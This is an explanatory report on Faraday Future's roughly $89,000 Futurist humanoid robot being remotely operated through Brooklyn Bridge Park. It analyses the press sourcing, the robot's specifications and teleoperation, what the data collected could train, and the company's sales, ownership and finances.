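# Faraday Future's $89,000 humanoid robot in Brooklyn Bridge Park

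## What happened in Brooklyn Bridge Park

On Sunday 25 October 2026, the California company Faraday Future walked a life-sized humanoid robot through Brooklyn Bridge Park, on the East River in New York. The robot moved among visitors, including children, while the company's chief technology officer, Hong Rao, operated a remote control. People accompanying the robot said it was there to learn how to interact with humans and might eventually be used as a babysitter, teacher or companion. Press reports put its price at about $89,000.

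Faraday Future, based in El Segundo, near Los Angeles, started in 2014 as a maker of luxury electric cars. It sold very few of them, which Washenko (2026) joked about in the headline of *After successfully selling over 15 cars, Faraday Future would now like you*. In February 2026 the company began selling robots, and CleanTechnica's *Faraday Future Pushes Into the AI Future With Three New Robots* (2026) covered the launch. Jerry Wang, the company's global executive chair, discussed the robots as a further line of business in an interview with Luo (2026), in *Q+A*.

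### The outing

The fullest account of the day is 星島日報's *AI機械人現身公園學習互動* (roughly, "AI robot appears in park to learn interaction", 2026), a short Chinese-language item in the American edition of the newspaper, Sing Tao in English. According to the article, the robot strolled through the park, sang to children, danced with people in the crowd and looked out at Manhattan. More than ten smiling women posed for photographs with it in front of the Brooklyn and Manhattan Bridges. The article also says visitors showed no fear of the robot, which was as big as they were. It gives no times, so the order of the singing, dancing and photographs is unclear.

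The people accompanying the robot, whom the paper did not name, said the purpose was for it to "cultivate feelings" and learn to "interact". The first phrase, 培養感情, ordinarily describes two people growing closer. The third job they listed for the robot to do eventually was 伴侶, a word that usually means a life partner. The English-language coverage used the word "companionship", which could mean only keeping a lonely person company. Without the speakers' own English words, it is unclear which they meant.

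In the October reports, the babysitter idea came from unnamed staff or associates talking in a park. The company made a similar pitch on the record in December, when Wang told Agence France-Presse that parents would love their children to get familiar with the robot. The agency's report, which Japan Today ran as *Humanoid AI robot seeks to win over skeptical New Yorkers*, described the company as pitching the robot first of all as a parenting aide. This shows that the company is serious about the proposal, though not whether a robot can do the job.

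The most useful fact in the coverage is that Hong Rao was operating the robot. When another company's humanoid, a Unitree G1, met visitors in the same park in March, The Nerd Stash could not establish who was controlling it, or whether anyone was. In October the press had the operator's name and job title. But Rao is far from a typical customer, since a chief technology officer presumably knows what the robot does badly and can avoid it. Good performance under Rao's control is therefore weak evidence of how the same robot would perform with a parent or a teacher holding the remote. Sing Tao also wrote only that Rao was operating the robot at the time, so a colleague may have taken a turn.

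### What "humanoid", "embodied" and "autonomous" mean here

A humanoid robot has a head, a trunk, two arms and two legs, and is designed to move roughly like a person. The term describes the robot's shape, so it applies whether a person or software controls the legs.

Embodied AI senses and acts through a physical body, unlike a chatbot, which handles only words, sounds and pictures. Faraday Future shortens the term to EAI and uses it in product and company names. The body doesn't have to look human, and Geeky Gadgets reported that the company also applies the term to FX Navi, a four-legged robot for homes and classrooms that starts at $1,990. CleanTechnica preferred the term "physical AI", which it described as giving powerful AI tools a robot as a front end.

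Under remote control, or teleoperation, a person at a distance decides all or some of what the robot does. Autonomy means the robot chooses its own actions. The same robot can be autonomous in one task and remote-controlled in another, even within the same few seconds.

If Rao pushed a stick forward, the robot would have to bend its knees, shift its weight and correct itself when a foot landed on uneven ground, many times a second. Nobody could control all those joints by hand from a small remote, so software almost certainly kept the robot balanced while Rao decided where it went.

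It is less clear what triggered the singing. Rao may have pressed a button that started a recording, or the robot's speech software may have picked up a child's request and responded with a song. The second explanation is conceivable because AFP found in December that the robot could respond to voice prompts when someone had set it up properly. A child would see and hear much the same thing either way, but only the second would show that the robot can respond to a child.

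The summary of IBTimes UK's *An $89K AI Robot Is Learning to Interact With Humans in NYC* (2026) says that developers "collected data for future applications". This suggests that people made recordings in the park for engineers to use later in training software. The robot itself may not have learned anything during the visit, although the headline says it was learning.

### Where the story came from

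Sing Tao credited the New York Post, whose story appears to be the source of most later coverage. The Chinese paper took its information about the robot's maker, operator and price from the Post, and based its description of the crowd on video shot in the park.

Two small details in the Chinese text suggest that the paper worked from English copy and had nobody of its own there. It rendered Rao's name in Chinese characters and marked them as a phonetic guess, though a Chinese-language reporter who had met Rao could have asked for the right ones. It also printed "Manhattan Bridges" in English beside the Chinese for the Manhattan Bridge, most likely left over from a phrase such as "the Brooklyn and Manhattan Bridges". The paper illustrated the story with a stock picture.

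The timing also suggests that IBTimes UK had no reporter in the park on Sunday. The British site published at 8:40 on Monday morning London time, which was 4:40 a.m. in New York, and Sing Tao published about an hour and twenty minutes later, so neither had a working day in which to call the company. IBTimes UK also used a stock photograph of a robotic hand, which it labelled as illustrative. This evidence is not conclusive, but an outlet with a reporter there would normally have its own picture.

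IBTimes UK reports in its summary that developers collected data, but Sing Tao's Chinese item mentions only learning. Perhaps the Post reported the data collection and Sing Tao cut it for length, or perhaps IBTimes UK heard it from the company or inferred it from the mention of learning. The claim is plausible, since a company training a robot to keep people company has good reason to record its interactions with them, but it is less well supported than the walk, the dance or the remote control.

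The Post is therefore the outlet most likely to have had a reporter in the park, since someone had to learn Rao's name and hear the robot's companions explain themselves. But a reporter could have done both by telephone after seeing the video. It is safest to treat the October stories as one original account with retellings, plus some video. Sing Tao and IBTimes UK agree on the price, the place and the three future jobs, but that adds little support, because two retellings of the same story would agree even if it were wrong.

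Two other pieces of coverage look more independent but are less clearly about the park. The Christian Post's *Robotics company Faraday Future promotes $90K AI-powered Humanoid robot in NYC* (2026) reported that New Yorkers "gawked and wrestled with a mix of emotions" over the weekend. It called the firm Faraday Future EAI Robotics Ecosystem. The longer name reflects a reorganisation in 2026, when a separate company, FFR for short, took over Faraday Future's robot business. FF EAI Robotics Ecosystem (2026) gave investors more details of the deal on 18 October. Coverage under either name is about the same robots.

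CBS News' *Video shows humanoid AI robot roaming NYC streets* (2026), a local television report from about 26 October, covered a humanoid that stopped pedestrians in Manhattan. It may well have been the same robot, since FFR was in Manhattan that Monday for its stock-market listing ceremony, as FF EAI Robotics Ecosystem (2026) had announced the week before. But CBS's summary does not name the robot's maker and places the scene in Manhattan, so the report does not corroborate what happened in Brooklyn.

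The listing also bears on why the robot was in the park. The Christian Post used the word "promotes", IBTimes UK used "demonstrated", and the robot's companions talked of learning. A walk past hundreds of phone cameras the day before an investor event makes good publicity. It could also have produced useful recordings, and a company short of time might well want both. The reports don't show which purpose came first in the planning.

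### How people took it

Accounts of the bystanders' mood differ. Sing Tao described happy people who were not afraid, but its last paragraph called the afternoon a "dystopian scene" and recalled a Nobel-winning AI expert's warning to Congress that humanity must befriend increasingly "conscious" robots or risk extinction. No visitor in the story expressed such gloom. The Christian Post reported mixed feelings among New Yorkers, and CBS mentioned both curiosity and concern in its video title.

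These accounts may all be true. The Christian Post was writing about a weekend and CBS about Manhattan, where a pedestrian on an errand reacts to a robot differently from a family on a Sunday outing. Video of the people around the robot will also make a crowd look keener than it was, because people delighted by a dancing robot walk over and pose, while those uneasy about it take their children to another part of the park. Nobody appears to have counted how many visitors kept their distance.

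### Which robot it was

Sing Tao did not name the model, and neither did IBTimes UK in its headline or summary. The price is the best clue. Faraday Future's full-size humanoid is the Futurist, and the version that the company launched in June 2026 lists at $89,900. A headline writer who drops the last digits of that figure gets $89,000, and one who rounds it gets the $90,000 of The Christian Post. (Sing Tao used a word that means the cost of building the robot, 造價, but a build cost that happened to match the list price so closely would be a strange coincidence.)

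In December, an AFP reporter watched an $89,000 robot called "Futurist" walk down Fifth Avenue. Wang called it the company's most sophisticated model. AFP said smaller, cheaper models are also available, but those would not match the price or size of the robot in the park. That robot was therefore almost certainly a Futurist, though the identification rests on matching a price and a description across six weeks.

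### What the reports leave out

Sing Tao published the fullest account of the day, but its website lists the item's reading time as under a minute. The item does not report how long the robot stayed in the park, how many people came with it, how close children got, or whether it stumbled.

The unreported details about the children matter most, because the robot's makers would like it to look after children. It is not reported whether the data consisted of video of faces, voices, the robot's own movements, Rao's commands, or some mixture. It is also not reported whether anyone asked parents before the robot sang to their children or recorded them, or whether a sign or staff member told visitors about the recording. Nor is it reported who started the songs, or whether the people dancing with the robot knew that a man nearby was steering it.

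The newspaper item was only a few hundred characters long, so things it doesn't mention may still have happened. Rao's colleagues, for example, may have spoken to every parent in the park. The company knows who was there and what its own equipment recorded, so it could fill most of these gaps in a page.

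## The robot, its remote control and the data it can collect

The robot's equipment and the way its operator controls it determine what anyone could have recorded in the park. Faraday Future's launch release for the current model gives the robot's size, strength and battery capacity, but does not cover its cameras, its microphones or the software that keeps it upright. Documents about the previous model and about a very similar robot from another manufacturer provide some of the missing details.

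### What $89,900 buys

Faraday Future (2026) gave details of the "All-New Futurist" on 23 June, at the Automate trade show in Chicago. The robot stands about 5 feet 8 inches (173 cm) tall and weighs about 121 pounds (55 kg). It has 31 degrees of freedom, not counting its hands. A degree of freedom is one independent way of moving, so a shoulder that can swing, lift and twist has three. The knees can produce up to 320 newton metres of torque, or turning force. The two batteries store 1,152 watt-hours in total, which the company estimates is enough for about six hours of continuous operation.

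The price includes a $10,000 "premium Skills package", so the robot alone costs $79,900. The June release doesn't itemise the package, but *FF EAI Robotics*, a catalogue from the retailer RobotShop, itemises the one for an earlier, more expensive model. That package has 17 social gestures (including a handshake, a V-sign and tai chi), eight "special motions", five poses for photographs, four ways of looking around and six modes of locomotion. It also has a synthetic voice and can play stored audio files. If the June package is similar, an operator could have produced most of what the robot did in the park by choosing from a menu.

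The June release mentions reception, hosting, education, research, warehouse work and "selected home-assistance scenarios" as uses for the Futurist, but not looking after children. In its February launch announcement, which supplied the text of IMPO's *EV Maker Faraday Future Launches Three New Robots*, the company gave the family role to a smaller robot, the FF Master, which it suggested could study with a buyer's children and chat with their grandparents. The Futurist was for hotels, showrooms, museums and schools, with homes to follow in "the next phase". The June specifications don't explain why the company later pitched the Futurist to parents.

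### The $34,990 version

The February Futurist started at $34,990, and its skills package cost another $5,000. The announcement in IMPO described a robot with several cameras, a lidar (which measures distances with a laser), touch sensors, an NVIDIA Orin computer and 28 motors.

Most of the equipment in the announcement belonged to the Futurist Ultra, which cost $119,990 plus $20,000 for skills. According to the specification table in Faraday Future's *FF Futurist*, the starting model, at $34,990, had 23 degrees of freedom and a speaker but no microphone, hands, cameras, lidar or face display.

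The June price of a Futurist with its skills package was therefore more than double the February price of the starting model, but more than a third below that of the Ultra. The Ultra seems the fairer comparison for a robot that answers questions. Prices have spread out since then. *Faraday Future Launches 5 New Robots* (Koetsier, 2026) described a September range from $9,990 for a hip-high humanoid to $137,900 for an industrial one.

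The cheap February model is also a reason not to assume that a full-size Futurist has cameras. AFP's December report in Japan Today mentions "digital eyes", but eyes on a screen may have no camera behind them. The same robot could respond to voice prompts, so it needed a microphone somewhere. The June model probably has cameras too, since the company proposes it for warehouse handling, which would be hard without them. However, the release doesn't list cameras or name the onboard computer. According to the release, a future Ultra version will have NVIDIA's Jetson Thor computer and will be able to charge itself.

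The claimed running time of six hours probably assumes that the robot spends much of that time standing. The February base model carried 690 watt-hours, which the company rated at 4.5 hours of standing and talking or 1.5 hours of walking, so it used about 150 watts standing and 460 watts walking. The new robot carries 1,152 watt-hours, and lasting six hours would mean averaging 192 watts, much closer to the old standing figure. It is lighter and may walk more efficiently, but at the old walking rate its batteries would last two and a half hours.

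Faraday Future advertises a "friendly household assistant" on its page for the February models, but adds in a footnote that such uses "represent potential future functionality". The commercial and public roles it lists, including teaching assistant, have no such footnote. The company also advises individual buyers to understand the limitations of humanoid robots before buying one.

### Who builds it

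Werner reports in *Faraday Future Introduces Software for Humanoid and Quadruped Robots* that the Chinese manufacturer AGIBOT supplied the hardware for the February robots and Faraday Future added its own software. Werner wrote this before the June model existed, so the report doesn't establish who makes the robot in the park.

However, the specifications support the same conclusion. AGIBOT sells a full-size humanoid, the A3, and nearly all its published figures match the June Futurist's. The A3's torque figure comes from a distributor's datasheet, RBTX's *AGIBOT A3*, which gives it for the strongest joint without naming the joint.

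| | Futurist, February 2026 | Futurist Ultra, February 2026 | Futurist, June 2026 | AGIBOT A3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price with skills package | $39,990 | $139,990 | $89,900 | On request |
| Height | 169 cm | 169 cm | About 173 cm | 173 cm |
| Weight | About 64 kg | About 69 kg | About 55 kg | 55 kg |
| Degrees of freedom | 23, no hands | 28, plus hands | 31, excluding hands | 31 |
| Peak torque | 270 N·m (knee) | 270 N·m (knee) | 320 N·m (knee) | 320 N·m (joint) |
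| Battery | 690 Wh | 690 Wh | 1,152 Wh | 1,152 Wh |
| Claimed running time | 4.5 h standing, 1.5 h walking | 3 h standing, 1.5 h walking | About 6 h | Up to 10 h |

Two unrelated design teams could both build a 55-kilogram robot, but they would be unlikely to also choose the same unusual battery capacity. The two robots share another unusual feature. AFP watched the Futurist sit down in its travel case, lean back and lift its ankles level with its head, and AGIBOT advertises "autonomous case loading and unloading" for the A3. AGIBOT (2026) also announced an A3 Ultra with an NVIDIA Thor computer and autonomous charging, the same two features that Faraday Future promised for its next Ultra.

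Koetsier's account of the September launch fits this too. Faraday Future told him that its software was already American and that assembly in the United States would start in a year, which implies that the robots were assembled elsewhere at the time.

The June Futurist is therefore very probably a version of the A3. This is an inference, because AGIBOT's page doesn't mention Faraday Future and the June release doesn't mention AGIBOT.

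If the inference is right, the A3's documents are relevant to the proposed jobs. AGIBOT markets the robot as "born for the stage", for dancing, martial arts and theme parks, which is close to what it did in Brooklyn. The company warns that the abilities in its demonstrations "are not enabled by default" and may need further programming. That would fit AFP's experience in December, when the robot did not answer its reporter. RBTX lists a payload of 5 kg per arm, so both arms together could on paper hold about the weight of a one-year-old, but that figure doesn't show whether the robot could hold a load that moves.

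### How the operator and the software share control

Neither Faraday Future nor AGIBOT explains on its product pages how the robot keeps its balance, a problem that any two-legged robot with a hand-held remote has to solve. *SONIC* (Luo, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes one solution in detail. The researchers, who work at the chip company NVIDIA, tested their software on a Unitree G1, the model that met visitors in Brooklyn Bridge Park in March. Their paper shows how such control typically works, but the Futurist's software may differ.

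When the operator pushes a stick forward, the remote sends a direction and a speed. In SONIC, a program called the planner turns these into 0.8 to 2.4 seconds of natural-looking movement that starts from the robot's recent pose. The planner can make a new plan every tenth of a second, and it replans immediately if the operator changes the command. The software also smooths out unrealistic commands, so a sudden shove on the stick shouldn't make the robot lurch.

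A whole-body controller then makes the robot follow the plan. It reads the angle and speed of each joint, how fast the body is turning and which way is down, and it keeps the last ten sets of readings to predict what comes next. From these it calculates a target angle for every joint, and the motors move the joints towards those angles. If a child leaned on the robot, the controller would have to restore the robot's balance, because the operator has no control for doing so.

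Luo and colleagues trained the controller on motion capture, which records performers' movements as a moving 3D skeleton. They fitted about 700 hours of these recordings to the G1's body, then removed movements the robot couldn't physically do, such as climbing stairs and sitting. That left 611 hours, or more than 100 million frames at 50 frames a second. In simulation, the controller practised copying the movements and earned a higher score the closer it came. The team also pushed the simulated robot at random so that it would learn to recover. Training took seven days on 128 processors.

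In the simulator where it was trained, the largest version of the controller followed 99.6% of 7,016 movement clips that were not in its training data. In a different simulator, it followed 98.5%. The team counted an attempt as a failure if the height of the pelvis, a hand or a foot strayed more than 25 centimetres from the recording. On the real G1, the controller completed 123 of 124 movement sequences.

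In another test, which was closer to steering with a control stick, the team gave the simulated robot speed commands from zero to 5 metres per second. It stayed upright in 197 of 200 runs. With a rival controller designed specifically for walking, it stayed upright in 86.

Some weaknesses matter more near children than in a laboratory. The real robot's feet missed their intended positions by an average of 5.4 centimetres, against 2.9 in simulation, and misplacing a foot is a common cause of tripping. The researchers also acknowledge that they didn't formally address safety over long periods of use, and that the robot may lose its balance in extreme conditions or very dynamic movements. One failure in 124 is an excellent research result, but the clips in the collection last between one second and three minutes, so we can't use it to calculate how often the robot would fall in an afternoon.

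The same controller can work with much more human input, or with almost none. An operator can wear a virtual-reality headset, ankle trackers and hand controllers, and the robot copies their whole body. With a gamepad, the operator chooses only where the robot goes, how fast and in what style. The operator can also type "dance like a monkey" and leave the movements to the software, or play music and have it generate a dance. Another AI model can also choose the robot's actions from its camera feed, without an operator. A bystander watching a robot dance would have trouble telling which of these methods was in use, and experimenters have exploited this by hiding the operator.

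Public sources only partly describe how the Futurist can be controlled. In October Rao had a small remote control. The February Ultra offered preset routines and, with an extra accessory, virtual-reality control. The company also listed autonomous navigation between set points, accurate to within 10 centimetres. The June model may well have all of these features. None of the accounts of the day in Brooklyn mentions the robot navigating by itself, and it didn't need to, since an operator was controlling it.

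### Speech and song

Speech can run separately from walking because the language model doesn't need data on the position of the robot's feet. A microphone picks up a question, software turns the sound into text, the language model writes a reply, and a synthetic voice reads it out through a speaker.

Wang told AFP that the Futurist speaks 30 to 40 languages, though in February the company had claimed up to 50. AFP also reported that the robot has built-in ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, which can help children with homework. The June release doesn't mention ChatGPT, so this claim depends on AFP's report. It is believable, because connecting a chatbot to a microphone and a speaker is far easier than building a robot that walks. ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's servers, so the robot presumably sends each question there over a network, including questions from children.

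If such a robot gave good homework help, that would be evidence of ChatGPT's abilities. A parent could get similar answers from a phone, and they wouldn't show whether the robot can tell when a child is upset or step around a toddler on the floor.

The robot's singing in the park may have been a stored audio file that someone played. The skills package for the February Ultra included audio playback, and the June robot probably had the same feature. This is a simpler explanation than the robot responding to a child's request, but it doesn't rule that out.

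### From a recording to training data

An afternoon of collecting data among children might help teach the robot to be good with them, depending on what the developers recorded and how well the recordings can be matched with one another.

Imitation learning trains a robot to reproduce recorded examples of a task. The software learns to predict the operator's next action from the robot's sensor readings at a given moment, so the readings and actions have to line up in time. If a picture of an apple is paired with a hand movement from two seconds earlier, the robot will learn to grab at the wrong moment. Developers also need to know how each attempt ended, so that they don't train the robot to copy failures.

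The second half of the SONIC work shows that a robot can learn tasks from good recordings. Operators in virtual-reality equipment steered the G1 through household tasks, and the team used the recordings to train a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and instructions and produces movements. The robot then attempted the tasks by itself. After 300 demonstrations, it walked to a table, picked up an apple and put it on a plate in 18 of 20 attempts. After 200, it opened a bin by stepping on the pedal in 7 of 10. The hardest task was to carry a drinks can to the bin, open the lid with one foot and throw the can in. After 1,000 demonstrations with various objects, the robot succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts.

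Luo and colleagues compared two ways of representing the robot's movements on three of the tasks. The model succeeded 68% of the time on average when it predicted compact codes that the controller already used, but only 27% of the time when it predicted explicit body poses. With body poses, it never got the can into the bin.

A steered walk through a park produces a much less detailed record of actions. If the Futurist had working cameras and the developers saved everything, they would have video, sound, the position of every joint and the operator's commands. The joint positions would be of little use for teaching the robot to walk, because they come from a controller that can already make it walk, though a stumble might be informative. The commands would consist of directions, speeds and the occasional choice of a routine. They would include nothing about how to hold a cup or fasten a shoe,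 since nobody demonstrated either.

Recordings of the operator's steering could be useful for training. When a child ran across the robot's path, the operator presumably slowed or turned it, and many such moments might teach a robot to walk politely through a crowd. But a person standing beside the robot can see things its cameras can't. If the operator stopped it because a toddler was coming up from behind, out of the cameras' view, the recording would show a stop with no visible cause, and software could copy the stop without learning the reason. A careful operator also avoids near misses, so the recordings would contain few examples of recovering from trouble, which NVIDIA's random pushes were meant to provide.

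Deciding what counts as success is even harder. It is easy to tell whether a robot has put an apple on a plate. But if the robot sings and a four-year-old goes quiet, the child may be enchanted or frightened, and someone who knows the child would have to say which. Without that judgement, the recording shows what the robot did but not whether it should do it again.

The developers may have had the more modest aim of finding out whether the microphone works in wind, whether the network connection holds, and what children ask a robot. An outing is a good way to learn this, and recordings from it would help engineers fix faults even if they never trained a model on them. Data collection is part of the company's stated plan. The June release describes a "flywheel" in which robots in use supply data, the data improve the software, and better software sells more robots. In that release, however,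 the product with a "full embodied-AI data collection toolchain" is the Faber S, an industrial machine with two long arms.

### Three hours in the park against 611

If the October outing lasted three hours, that would be about 0.5% of the 611 hours that went into SONIC. At 50 frames a second, it would be 540,000 frames, compared with more than 100 million for SONIC. One robot making a three-hour visit every weekend would need almost four years to reach 611 hours. A hundred robots working three hours a day would reach that total early on the third day, which is why a company with such a plan would want many robots in use.

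The comparison overstates the value of the park data, because SONIC's training set covered 8,447 kinds of movement by many different performers, chosen for variety, while an afternoon of strolling and posing repeats a few. All 611 hours of SONIC's data were also used to teach a robot to move, and they don't cover decisions such as when to fetch a parent.

The comparison may also understate the value of a park visit, because large totals aren't always necessary. If each of the 300 apple demonstrations took half a minute (Luo and colleagues don't give the length in their results), they would take two and a half hours altogether, less than the imagined visit. The demonstrations were enough for one narrow task because the controller and AI model had already had extensive training. A few hours can therefore be very useful when an operator spends them repeating one task with a clear ending. The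 descriptions of the day in Brooklyn, with its songs, dances and photographs, don't resemble that kind of session.

### From household tasks to minding a child

Humanoids don't always need a remote control like the one used in October. The G1 did its household tasks with no operator, and it succeeded 75% of the time on average across all five kinds of task that Luo and colleagues set. These results apply only to the G1 and its software, so Faraday Future would have to test its own robot before claiming similar results.

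Such results make a capable domestic robot more plausible, but they are little evidence of whether a robot could mind a child, and higher scores on the same tasks wouldn't change that. Putting an apple on a plate has a known end, and a robot can attempt it many times while someone counts the successes. At a 90% success rate, the robot would place ten apples in a row without a mistake only about 35% of the time, if the mistakes were independent. A household can tolerate that because someone can pick up a dropped apple.

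Childcare has few such countable attempts. Most of an afternoon passes without incident, and a babysitter's worth depends heavily on noticing the rare moment when a child puts a coin in its mouth or climbs towards a window. A robot could miss every such moment and still appear to do well on most days. To measure its reliability, researchers would need to stage many emergencies safely, probably with dolls or in simulation, and record how often the robot noticed in time and what it did next.

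## What the company's figures and filings show

Faraday Future's announcements and securities filings show the sequence of events and who owns the robot business, and they give some idea of how many full-size robots customers have bought. Neither the news coverage nor the timing of the outing is enough to establish whether it was mainly a test or a promotion.

### The months before the outing

The robot business was less than nine months old in October. Faraday Future launched its first three robots in early February at the National Automobile Dealers Association convention. The company's founder and co-chief executive, YT Jia, said car dealers would be a big part of its sales growth, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Faraday Future Says New Robot Business Not a Pivot, but a Plus*. The company then launched a wider range in two stages, on 16 and 23 June (Faraday Future, 2026),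 and five more robots in September. On 29 September, FF EAI Robotics Ecosystem (2026), or FFR, announced that it would take over the whole robot business.

The two companies signed the deal on 12 October and completed it on Friday 23 October. Rao steered the robot through the park on Sunday. At 7:56 that evening, New York time, Faraday Future (2026) announced that it was moving Jia's weekly investor report to Monday, the day of FFR's listing ceremony and investor day at Nasdaq. FFR filed its notice of the completed deal at 11:30 a.m. on Monday. At 5 p.m., in a release from New York, FF EAI Robotics Ecosystem (2026) forecast record sales for October and introduced FF OmniMind, which it called a unified AI brain for all its robots.

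FFR had already traded on Nasdaq for years under other names, so the "listing ceremony" did not mark an initial public offering. The company paid for the robot business in shares, and the acquisition itself brought in no cash.

### What FFR was and who controls it

FFR was called Qualigen Therapeutics in September 2025, when Faraday Future led an investment of about $41 million in it and described it as a public company moving into cryptocurrency and "Web3" (Faraday Future, 2025). It then changed its name to AIxCrypto Holdings and, in 2026, to FF EAI Robotics Ecosystem.

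The same people held senior positions on both sides of the robot deal. AIxCrypto Holdings disclosed in a filing that it had engaged Jia as its chief adviser effective 2 October 2025, two days after Faraday Future announced that the investment had closed. Jerry Wang, Faraday Future's executive chair, was also FFR's chief executive until the deal closed. Wang then became FFR's executive chairman and Jia its chief executive, according to filing text quoted in secwatch.observer's *FF EAI Robotics closes Faraday Future robotics acquisition* (2026). Both kept their posts at Faraday Future.

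FF EAI Robotics Ecosystem (2026) valued the deal at about $200 million and its own shares at $2.246 each, a premium of about 50%. The robot business had taken in about $2.3 million in the first nine months of the year, so the price was roughly 65 times its annual revenue at that rate. Investors sometimes pay such multiples for young companies, but the price would be better evidence of the robots' value if an unconnected buyer had agreed to it.

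The published share count doesn't account for the full $200 million price. secwatch.observer's *Faraday Future closes $200M robotics sale to FFR* (2026), a machine-written summary of Faraday Future's filing, gives the payment as 66.8 million shares after conversion of the preferred stock. At $2.246 each, those shares come to about $150 million, which leaves about $50 million unexplained.

On 27 November FF EAI Robotics Ecosystem (2026) announced that Faraday Future owned about $41 million of FFR's equity. That figure may cover only some of the shares or use a different valuation method, so it isn't safe to treat the difference between it and the $200 million from five weeks earlier as a loss.

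Ownership and control of FFR are also separate. Gasgoo's *FFAI Q3 Report* (2026) states that Faraday Future will own about 66% of FFR once shareholders approve the conversion of the preferred stock. For 18 months, Faraday Future can't sell the shares it received. However, according to secwatch.observer's summary, FFGP gets more than half of the votes and can choose four of the seven directors. The initials probably stand for FF Global Partners, a partnership of current and former Faraday Future managers.

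Faraday Future and FFR share their most senior managers, and both report the results of the same robot business, so FFR's announcements don't independently confirm Faraday Future's.

### Deposits, shipments and sales

At the February launch, the company announced more than 1,200 units under deposit. Jalopnik's *Faraday Future Pretends It Makes Humanoid Robots Now, Too* quoted the press release, which defined these as units "covered by non-binding and non-refundable B2B deposits". This means business customers had paid deposits they couldn't get back but had no obligation to buy the robots.

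This total is stronger evidence of demand if the deposits are large, but the quoted definition doesn't give an amount. A dealer who puts down $5,000 per robot probably expects to sell it, while a $50 deposit may only be meant to hold a place in the queue. The total also counts units rather than customers, so a few dealers could account for most of it, and it doesn't separate humanoids from robot dogs.

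Shipments are better evidence than deposits. The company began deliveries in late February, and its running totals, which are all its own counts, give a rough idea of how many it shipped each month.

| Date | Total to date | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| End of April | 68 | First-quarter earnings call |
| End of August | 552 | September securities filing |
| End of September | 817 | October total minus October's 351 |
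| End of October | 1,168 | Company announcement |
| End of November | 1,597 | October total plus November's 429 |

The April figure comes from a call transcript on Webull, and the August figure from secwatch.observer's *Faraday Future regains Nasdaq equity compliance* (2026). The company shipped an average of 121 robots a month from May to August, then 265 in September and 351 in October. FF EAI Robotics Ecosystem's *FF Robotics (FFR) Announces 429 Robots Sold in November* (2026) gives the latest monthly figure, 429 sold. In Gasgoo's *Jia Yueting's Robots Sell 351 Units in October* (2026), Jia forecast more than 400 in each of November and December, for a total of roughly 2,000 in 2026. After November, the company needed another 403 to reach 2,000.

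Shipments grew quickly, and they show that the company does deliver robots. But they took until November to pass the number of units under deposit in February. Some presumably went to customers who had never paid a deposit, so the totals don't show how many deposits became purchases.

In its October total, FF EAI Robotics Ecosystem (2026) counted "robot devices", a phrase that covers a wide range of products. The cheapest costs $299, according to Gasgoo's report on the third quarter. The FX Aegis, a robot dog, started at $2,499 in February. In mid-October, the company added a small humanoid for less than $2,500, which it described in FF EAI Robotics Ecosystem's *FF EAI Robotics (FFR) and FF Jointly Launch FF Nova* (2026) as a "Physical AI lab in a backpack". Each one sold adds as much to the total as a Futurist.

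### About a dozen full-size robots

In December, Wang said the company had so far sold around a dozen full-size robots, according to the AFP report in Japan Today.

Very few of the robots that the company counts as sold are the size of the one in the park. Twelve is about 1% of the 1,168 robots shipped by the end of October and about 0.75% of the total for the end of November, which is the closer match because AFP's reporter met Wang on 3 December.

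Twelve Futurists at the June price of $89,900 would bring in about $1.1 million. Twelve of the basic February model, without its skills package, would have brought in $420,000. The total could exceed $1.1 million only if some customers had bought the more expensive Futurist Ultra.

Revenue figures support Wang's number. By the end of September the company had shipped 817 robots, and its robot business had taken in about $2.3 million, or roughly $2,800 per robot, which is close to the price of a robot dog. The FF Master, the company's smaller humanoid, was priced at $19,990 in February. At that price, $2.3 million would have paid for only 115 robots, even if all the others had been free. At list prices, then, at least 86% of the shipments must have been something cheaper.

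These calculations assume that customers paid the list price and that the accounts include the full price of every robot shipped. Dealer discounts and robots rented out rather than sold would both lower the average, but neither is likely to change the conclusion that the company ships mostly small robots rather than Futurists.

The headline of the November announcement also includes the first deliveries of the FF Master Mini and an educational version of the Aegis to a California school district. The company is therefore already supplying robots for children to use, but these models are much smaller than the Futurist. Experience with a robot dog in a classroom with a teacher present would reveal little about leaving a child with a 55-kilogram humanoid.

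### Revenue and losses

FF EAI Robotics Ecosystem (2026) published the robot business's nine-month revenue on 12 November as an unaudited standalone figure. FFR completed the purchase after the quarter ended, so the figure isn't part of its consolidated accounts. 凤凰网's *贾跃亭FFR机器人业务前九个月收入约230万美元，毛利率约26%* (2026), a Chinese news item on the results, reported gross profit of about $593,000 on revenue of about $2.3 million. The business therefore kept about 26 cents of each dollar of revenue after the direct cost of the goods, but before paying for engineers, marketing and offices.

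Those other costs were far larger. Gasgoo put the robot business's net loss for the nine months at about $27.4 million, or $12 for every dollar of revenue. Faraday Future covered about $24.4 million of it. With a 26% margin and the same overheads, the business would have needed sales of about $108 million to break even, 47 times its actual sales. Such losses are common in a first year, and selling more robots would help because the margin is positive, but for now the business depends on outside money.

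Faraday Future's own finances are weak too:

- **2025:** The company had an operating loss of $331 million, according to *Faraday Future Posts $331M Loss, Rolls Off FX Super One*, a summary of its annual results. Its operations used $107.5 million in cash, and it raised $161.4 million from financing.
- **First half of 2026:** It lost $81.28 million on revenue of $1.35 million, as 杨 (2026), in *法拉第未来 2026 财年半年报*, reported. At the end of June it had liabilities of $278 million, and its equity (assets minus liabilities) was only $1.41 million.
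- **Third quarter of 2026:** It lost $9.8 million on revenue of $1.15 million, against a loss of $222.2 million a year earlier.

Gasgoo attributed the sharp third-quarter improvement to lower spending on cars and staff, reversals of earlier expenses, and a large write-down in 2025 that didn't recur. None of these means the company has found a way to make money.

The June equity figure also put the company below the $2.5 million that a Nasdaq standard requires. According to secwatch.observer's summary of the September filing, the company regained compliance as of 31 July, after reducing its debts and other liabilities. A company in this position has to keep investors interested, which gives it a strong reason to seek publicity. That reason applies all year, so it doesn't explain any particular outing.

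### Cars, critics and the company's reply

Much of the scepticism about the robots comes from the company's record with cars. Mobility Engineering Technology noted that Faraday Future had delivered fewer than 20 vehicles before the robot launch. The company reported shipping at least 18 times as many robots in October 2026 alone. On the *Full Year 2025 Faraday Future Intelligent Electric Inc Earnings Call*, co-chief executive Matthias Aydt said the company could expect revenue with a positive margin for the first time in 12 years.

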